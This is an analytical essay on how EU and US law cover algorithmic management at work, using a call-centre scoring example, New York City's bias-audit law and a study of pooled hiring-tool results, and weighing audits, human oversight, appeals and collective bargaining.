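The European Union gives platform workers much more protection than ordinary employees. They can get an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and can discuss it with a contact person who has the authority to do so. If the platform suspends an account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform must answer within two weeks. Only a human may decide to suspend or terminate an account. Platforms may not process any data on a worker's emotional state. This makes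 it illegal for them to judge a worker's mood from a transcript, which the AI Act's ban does not cover.

Article 12 of the directive also applies directly to the four-minute target, because it forbids platforms to use these systems in a way that "puts undue pressure on platform workers". This rule protects only people who have an employment relationship or whom the law treats as having one. A genuinely self-employed worker keeps the rights on data and explanations but not this one. However, the directive requires member states to presume employment where the facts show direction and control, unless the platform proves otherwise. Software that scores every call and threatens sanctions is good evidence of control.

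The directive still applies to a very small part of the workforce, as the OECD says, but its definition of a platform is wider than many people might expect. The service must be at least partly remote, be requested by a customer, depend on organising people's paid work, and use automated monitoring or decisions. Some call centres with home-based staff might meet all four conditions on a literal reading, although under the recitals a platform should play a significant part in matching demand with individual workers.

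Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Two days before the deadline, Human Rights Watch was still calling on governments to pass the necessary laws, in *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026). On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged them to do so "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). In a country that has missed the deadline, a worker generally cannot invoke the directive against a private company, so the fifth question has no good answer there yet.

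### Discrimination and safety law for everyone else

The ordinary employee with the fixed-rules software is still covered by two older bodies of law that apply regardless of the technology. EU anti-discrimination law prohibits rules that look neutral but put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can justify them. It also requires reasonable accommodation for disability. A worker whose stammer makes calls run past the six-minute limit, for example, could ask the call centre for a longer one.

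A pattern across workers is harder to challenge. If 20 of 100 workers from the ethnic majority receive warnings and 35 of 100 from a minority do, perhaps because the model scores some accents badly, each worker still sees only their own warning. Under EU law, the employer has to disprove discrimination only after a worker has established facts that suggest it. In the Meister case (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected job applicant had no right to see the employer's information, although a court could take a complete refusal to disclose it into account. The OECD is right that this is a serious weakness in countries that rely on individuals to bring claims. Orrick reports that the July 2026 amendments extend the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, which should make it easier for vendors and employers to look for such patterns themselves.

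Health and safety law is the most obvious law to apply to the four-minute target, since employers must assess and prevent risks from the way they organise work. The OECD suspects that this law has gaps on mental health, and thinks labour inspectors may lack the knowledge to deal with AI. Employers also see some uncertainty. In its response to a Commission consultation, BusinessEurope (2026), the European employers' federation, asked for clarification that the duty to assess risks covers psychosocial and ergonomic ones. Even with that clarification, the duty would not set a maximum number of calls an hour, so an inspector would have to show that this particular target endangers health.

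### The same software in the United States

If the call centre were in a US state with few protections, most of this law would not apply. The state would have no general counterpart to the GDPR, and an employer could usually discipline or dismiss a worker without giving reasons. Federal wiretapping law, which the OECD cites as regulation of workplace monitoring, allows an employer to record a call if one party consents. Federal safety law requires employers to remove recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The stress of a four-minute target would rarely qualify. It hardly matters here whether the system uses fixed rules or machine learning, because so little law applies to either.

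Anti-discrimination law applies to both, though most of it protects employees rather than independent contractors. Enforcement has weakened because President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to cases about neutral rules with unequal effects. Workers can still sue on their own.

Two of the OECD's American examples need correcting. The OECD names the Algorithmic Accountability Act alongside the GDPR as regulation that countries have introduced on automated decisions, but Congress never passed the bill, versions of which were introduced in 2019, 2022 and 2023. The OECD also refers to the executive order of October 2023, which called for principles and best practices on AI for workers. The order instructed federal agencies but created no rights for private-sector workers, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

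Some states have gone further. Since 2022, New York has required employers that monitor phone calls, email or internet use to tell new staff in writing. The call-centre worker would therefore learn about the recording but not about the score. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 requires employers to give notice when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, discipline and dismissal, and prohibits uses that have a discriminatory effect. It would cover the trained model, but it defines AI as systems that infer outputs from their inputs, much as the EU's Act does, so it probably excludes the manager's formula too.

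### New rules or better enforcement

The employers' group BusinessEurope argues that Europe already has enough law. It lists ten EU laws that govern AI at work, and says further requirements would delay the adoption of AI and undo the Commission's efforts at simplification. It would prefer a tool that gathers the existing requirements in one place. It also considers the Platform Work Directive too prescriptive and unsuitable as a model for other companies.

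Unions and many labour lawyers disagree. The European Trade Union Confederation calls for binding legislation on algorithmic management (ETUC, 2026). In a later statement on industriAll Europe's website, it says non-legislative measures will not bring the change workers need. *Regulating AI at Work* (2026), a policy brief based on the work of Jeremias Adams-Prassl's team at Oxford, finds the harms "largely unaddressed" by existing frameworks. Aloisi and De Stefano want the same minimum rights in every sector and for every technology, including human review, a duty to suspend harmful systems, and employer responsibility for software from outside vendors.

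The call-centre case partly supports each side. Of BusinessEurope's ten laws, the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive do not apply to an ordinary employee whose employer uses the fixed-rules version. The GDPR does apply, but even if fully enforced it would not limit a target or require the employer to explain a warning that a supervisor had properly reviewed. Only new rules can close these gaps in coverage. But a new law would not fix weak enforcement, because it would give the same overstretched inspectorates and data protection authorities more to enforce.

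The EU is moving slowly towards new rules. Members of the European Parliament voted by 451 to 45, with 153 abstentions, to ask the Commission for a law on algorithmic management (European Parliament, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, 2025). The Commission plans to cover this in a Quality Jobs Act. Its aims include more transparent automated decisions and protection from excessive monitoring (European Commission, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). In August, Angene cautioned that the Commission had not decided whether the act would be one directive or several instruments, or whether to propose new measures in every area (*The EU Quality Jobs Act*, 2026).

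The Commission had still not adopted the proposal in early December 2026. Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026) ("Unions ask the Commission to rework the quality jobs act") gives 15 December as the expected date. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, and the member states would have to put any directive into national law. The Platform Work Directive took five years from the Commission's proposal to the deadline for national law. At that pace, the call-centre employee would wait until the end of 2031.

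## Choosing a response and testing whether it works

The OECD's ten lists contain 42 possible measures, with a lot of repetition. Some concern jobs and skills, such as training, social protection for displaced workers and subsidies for small firms. Most of the measures on employers' use of software fall into six types, which solve different problems. If a call-centre worker already knows that software penalises calls over four minutes, requiring the employer to disclose the software won't help, and a bias audit won't help if the limit is equally harsh on everyone.

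The OECD does not explain how a government could tell that a measure has failed, so the last two columns below are inferences from what each measure is meant to do.

| Measure | Problem it addresses | What it needs | Sign of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Workers don't know that software is judging them | A notice that names the tool and its purpose, early enough to act on | Workers can't name the tools their employer uses |
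| Impact assessments and audits | Nobody has checked the system for harm | Real data, an independent auditor, a duty to act on bad results | Bad results change nothing |
| Human oversight | Software recommends something wrong or unfair | Time, evidence and authority to overrule it | Reviewers approve recommendations that are plainly wrong |
| Right to contest decisions | A wrong decision stands | Reasons, a deadline, a new reviewer | Almost nobody appeals, or almost nobody wins |
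| Limits on data collection | Employers collect too much | Clear prohibitions, inspectors who can examine the system | The employer still collects the data, or a close substitute |
| Worker consultation | The design ignores workers' interests | Early information, expertise, some power to change the design | The design is the same before and after |

### Notices, consent and limits on data

Disclosure costs little, and several other measures depend on it, since workers can't appeal against a score they don't know about. Counting notices is a poor test of whether workers are informed, because an employer can bury a notice in a privacy policy. A labour inspectorate would learn more by asking a sample of workers which tools their employer uses and comparing the answers with the employer's list.

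Consent is a weak safeguard for workers and job applicants. An applicant who must play an online game to be considered for a job can refuse, but will probably lose the job by refusing. The OECD doubts that consent means much when the employer has so much more power, and it adds that people can't give informed consent to a system nobody can explain. Its list of privacy measures nevertheless includes a right to opt out of the use of sensitive data. If no one in a company of 500 opts out, the workers may not mind, or they may be afraid to object. A complete ban on collecting heart-rate data, for example, protects workers even if they are afraid to opt out.

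### New York's bias audit

The OECD's example of an audit law is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. It forbids employers to use an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) requires the auditor to calculate an impact ratio for each sex and racial group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group.

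Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and the software advances 200 of the men and 90 of the women. The selection rates are 200/400 = 50% and 90/300 = 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 30/50 = 0.60. To reach the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80, the software would have had to advance 120 women.

However, Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and the four-fifths rule is only a federal rule of thumb. The employer can publish the 0.60 ratio and keep using the software. According to DCWP's *AEDT FAQ*, the law does not require any specific action in response to the results, although anti-discrimination law still applies. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* lists a missing audit, a missing summary and a missing notice as grounds for complaint, but not a low ratio.

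Interpreting the ratio also requires knowing the number of applicants. If 20 of 40 men and 9 of 30 women advance, the ratio is again 0.60, but a gap of that size could easily be chance. On a standard test, the gap is 1.7 standard errors in this small group and 5.3 in the earlier, larger group. The usual threshold for statistical significance is 1.96.

For tools that score people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can be misleading. If an employer interviews only the top 20 of 700 applicants, men and women could be equally likely to score above the median while the top 20 are nearly all men.

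### What the published audits leave out

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

The other 98% may not have broken the law, because the city counts a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. An employer that gives the software's score and an interview equal weight therefore isn't covered, and employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. *Null Compliance* (2024), an earlier study, found only 13 audit reports and concluded that an outsider can't tell whether a company without an audit is breaking the law or exempt from it.

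Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.80 in 53% of the published audits, so publication does reveal some disparities. But 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and these missing data can greatly affect the ratio. Suppose that in the example above another 100 people applied without stating their sex. If all 100 were women and the software rejected every one, the women's rate would be 90/400 = 22.5% and the ratio 0.45. If it advanced every one, the rate would be 190/400 = 47.5% and the ratio 0.95.

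Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. This is a worst case, because the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

Some audits had little to do with real applicants. The law allows "test data" when there is too little historical data, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores will show hardly any bias in a large enough sample, even if the software is biased against real applicants.

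### How pooled results can hide disparities

An auditor may also combine data from several employers that use the same tool, as DCWP's *AEDT Educational Roundtable with Audit Industry* confirms. Suppose a vendor's software advances 80 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants for a warehouse job, but 20 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants for a finance job. Across both jobs it advances half of each group, which gives a ratio of 1, but in the finance job alone the ratio for Black applicants is 0.40.

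There is now good evidence that pooling hides disparities in practice. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the records of pymetrics, a vendor whose software scores applicants on how they play online games. The data cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The vendor's researchers had published similarly reassuring pooled results.

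The Stanford-led team then analysed each position separately, as US guidelines on discrimination require. It counted a position as having an adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.80 and the gap was statistically significant. By that standard, 10.6% of the positions with enough data had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and 5.3% on Asian applicants. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people. If the software had recommended both groups at the rate of the most favoured group in these positions, it would have recommended about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people.

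Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, that the pattern was roughly over-selection for some jobs and under-selection for others. The published figures suggest that dilution mattered more. Only 0.5% of positions had an adverse impact on white applicants, so the positions with large gaps were probably hidden mostly by the many with small ones.

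The records end before New York began enforcing its law, so the study doesn't show that any particular New York audit was wrong. It also covers only one vendor, which used an unusual method, and about 60% of applicants had not given their race. Adverse impact is a reason to investigate an employer but doesn't prove illegal discrimination, because the employer may be able to show that the test is necessary for the job. Still, the study is very strong evidence against judging a tool by its pooled results.

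It also shows a limit of restricting data. The software never received an applicant's race or name, yet the results differed by race, presumably because patterns of play correlated with race. A vendor that collects no data on race also can't calculate an impact ratio for it. A government that wants both strict data limits and useful bias audits will have to let auditors hold some sensitive data that the hiring manager never sees.

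Even an audit of every position would miss the harm to people who are not recommended anywhere. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them, more than chance would produce. Each employer's results could still look fine, so only someone with data from many employers can detect this pattern.

### Enforcement in New York

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

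A low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because most calls are misdirected and applicants cannot see how the software treated anyone else. The department's commissioner, Mayuga (2025), told city councillors in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that it had not received a significant number of complaints. Mayuga also testified that the department is not an expert in AI or discrimination and got no new resources for the job.

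The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including staff training and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. It can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but employers don't expect anyone to check whether they comply.

Most of the law's faults look fixable. The city could require results for each position, prohibit invented data where real data exist, and keep a public register of audits, as Gerchick and colleagues propose. A pass mark is less straightforward, because a vendor can reach 0.80 by adjusting who gets through without making the tool any better at assessing women. The city would probably do better to investigate low ratios than to treat high ones as a safe harbour.

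### Reviewers who only approve

Human oversight is supposed to catch what an audit misses. It can fail if the supervisor approves everything, which is the usual worry, or if the reviewer never sees the mistakes, which may happen in high-volume hiring. At pymetrics, an average position drew 2,404 applications and the software recommended 58% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues did not observe the employers' final decisions, but they think it very likely that employers rejected the other 42% without anyone reading their applications. If so, a recruiter could carefully review every recommended applicant and still miss good candidates the software did not recommend.

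Bana advises employers to let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they fare. If the people the software would have rejected do as well as the rest, the software is screening out good candidates. This takes some interview time, but few other tests would reveal the mistake.

When a person reviews the software's recommendations, how often they disagree with it is hard to interpret. A supervisor who never rejects a recommended warning might be approving them without checking, or the recommendations might be good. Reviewers don't always defer to the software. In earlier research that Bommasani and colleagues cite, recruiters with fewer applications short-listed 18% to 31% of candidates from the bottom half of the ranking. An employer could find out more by slipping in some clearly wrong recommendations, such as a warning based on another worker's calls, and counting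 how many the supervisors catch. The supervisors would need time to listen to the calls, and no reason to fear that disagreeing will count against them.

The right to contest a decision gives workers a last chance to have a mistake corrected. The OECD suggests this right for decisions "made by an automatic decision-making tool". A legislator who copied that phrase could reproduce the gap in the GDPR, because the employer would reply that a supervisor made the decision. A better rule would cover any decision in which the software's output played a significant part. As with complaints in New York, a low number of appeals could mean that there are few mistakes or that workers don't trust the procedure. An inspectorate could find out which by rechecking a random sample of decisions. If 15% of the sample were wrong but only 1% of workers had won an appeal, the procedure would be failing.

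### Safeguards that firms already have

Many employers have adopted some of these measures without a specific law. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports that nearly 90% of managers in the 2024 survey said their firm had at least one safeguard for algorithmic management. Guidelines were the most common. The other options in the survey were risk assessments, regular audits, an ethics officer or board, a complaint channel, and consultation of workers or their representatives.

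A firm with an unused guideline counts towards the 90%, just like a firm that audits every tool and withdraws the bad ones. The figure doesn't show whether a firm's safeguard covers its riskiest tool or has ever changed a decision. The OECD calls for research on how well these measures work.

Nearly two-thirds of managers who use the tools also reported a problem with them, which is a reason to doubt that the safeguards work. If both figures describe the same managers, more than half of them have both a safeguard and a problem. This doesn't prove that the safeguards failed, because some firms may have introduced them in response to the problem. But the 90% figure isn't evidence that firms can be left to govern themselves.

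### Consultation and bargaining

Consultation is the measure with the most favourable survey evidence. In slides for parliamentarians, *Session on AI in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills*, Salvi Del Pero (2025) reported that 81% of consulted workers said AI had improved their performance, against 56% of workers whose employer had not consulted them. The same slide includes the line "Impact of AI is better when workers are consulted", which suggests that consultation caused the difference. But a company that consults its staff probably also trains them better and buys less oppressive software, and workers who like their employer may answer every question more favourably. These factors could explain some or even all of the gap of 25 percentage points.

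An experiment could separate these explanations, and the OECD has run something similar. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) describes a laboratory experiment with workers at three German manufacturing firms. Researchers altered a simulated algorithmic management system in ways meant to affect productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed the design. According to the abstract, such consultations can produce agreement on a design that participants judge to preserve the firm's productivity gains while improving job quality.

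That finding is about how people judged a simulation. The abstract reports no measured output, no number of participants and no comparison with firms that skipped the consultation, and it calls for further research with more participants, sectors and countries. A summary at the top of the article by Aloisi and De Stefano overstates the result when it presents the experiment as finding that consultation "preserved productivity gains". The experiment is encouraging evidence that the two sides can agree on a design, but it is still unknown whether that design would work as well on a factory floor.

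Germany is also a favourable place to try this. A German employer generally can't introduce technology that monitors workers without the works council's agreement or a conciliation board's ruling. Managers in the three firms were therefore used to talking to people who could block a system. The same conversation might end differently in a country where employers only have to consult workers.

The unions' main objection is that the OECD "stops short of addressing the fundamental power imbalance", as TUAC put it in its response to the OECD's 2025 paper on the manager survey. TUAC called for strong regulation and full collective bargaining rights. It noted that 63% of firms claim to consult workers but that the consultations mainly reach managers. It also cited Nordic evidence that algorithmic management does less harm where workers have substantial influence over company decisions.

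The objection applies at least as well to the 2024 paper. The OECD recognises the imbalance of power when it discusses consent, but its measures on social dialogue are limited to consulting workers, building AI expertise among their representatives and helping unions and employers' groups expand their membership. None of these gives workers the power to refuse anything. The 2025 paper went a little further by recommending that governments promote collective bargaining. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that bargaining has to cover a system's design and introduction, because workers who hear about it shortly before installation have no real influence.

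Employers start from a different problem, workers' skills. *Boosting Productivity and Business Growth*, by Business at OECD, the official business body at the OECD, stresses that AI should augment workers. It cites research by the staffing company Adecco in which only 25% of workers had completed AI training related to their jobs. The focus on skills matches the OECD's own proposals on training, and few unions would object to it. But a course in using AI doesn't help someone whose software allows too little time per call. On new rules for algorithmic management, BusinessEurope still has the clearest employer position, which is that existing law is sufficient.

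Bargaining has drawbacks that its supporters tend to overlook. It can delay useful tools, it needs union negotiators who understand the software, and it does little for workers without a union. Even so, TUAC has the stronger argument when the dispute is about how hard people should work. No audit or notice can settle whether a call should take four minutes or six, because the dispute comes from the opposing interests of employers and workers, not from a defect in the software. Job applicants, however, usually have no union at the firm that rejects them, so they depend on audits and on an agency that reads them.
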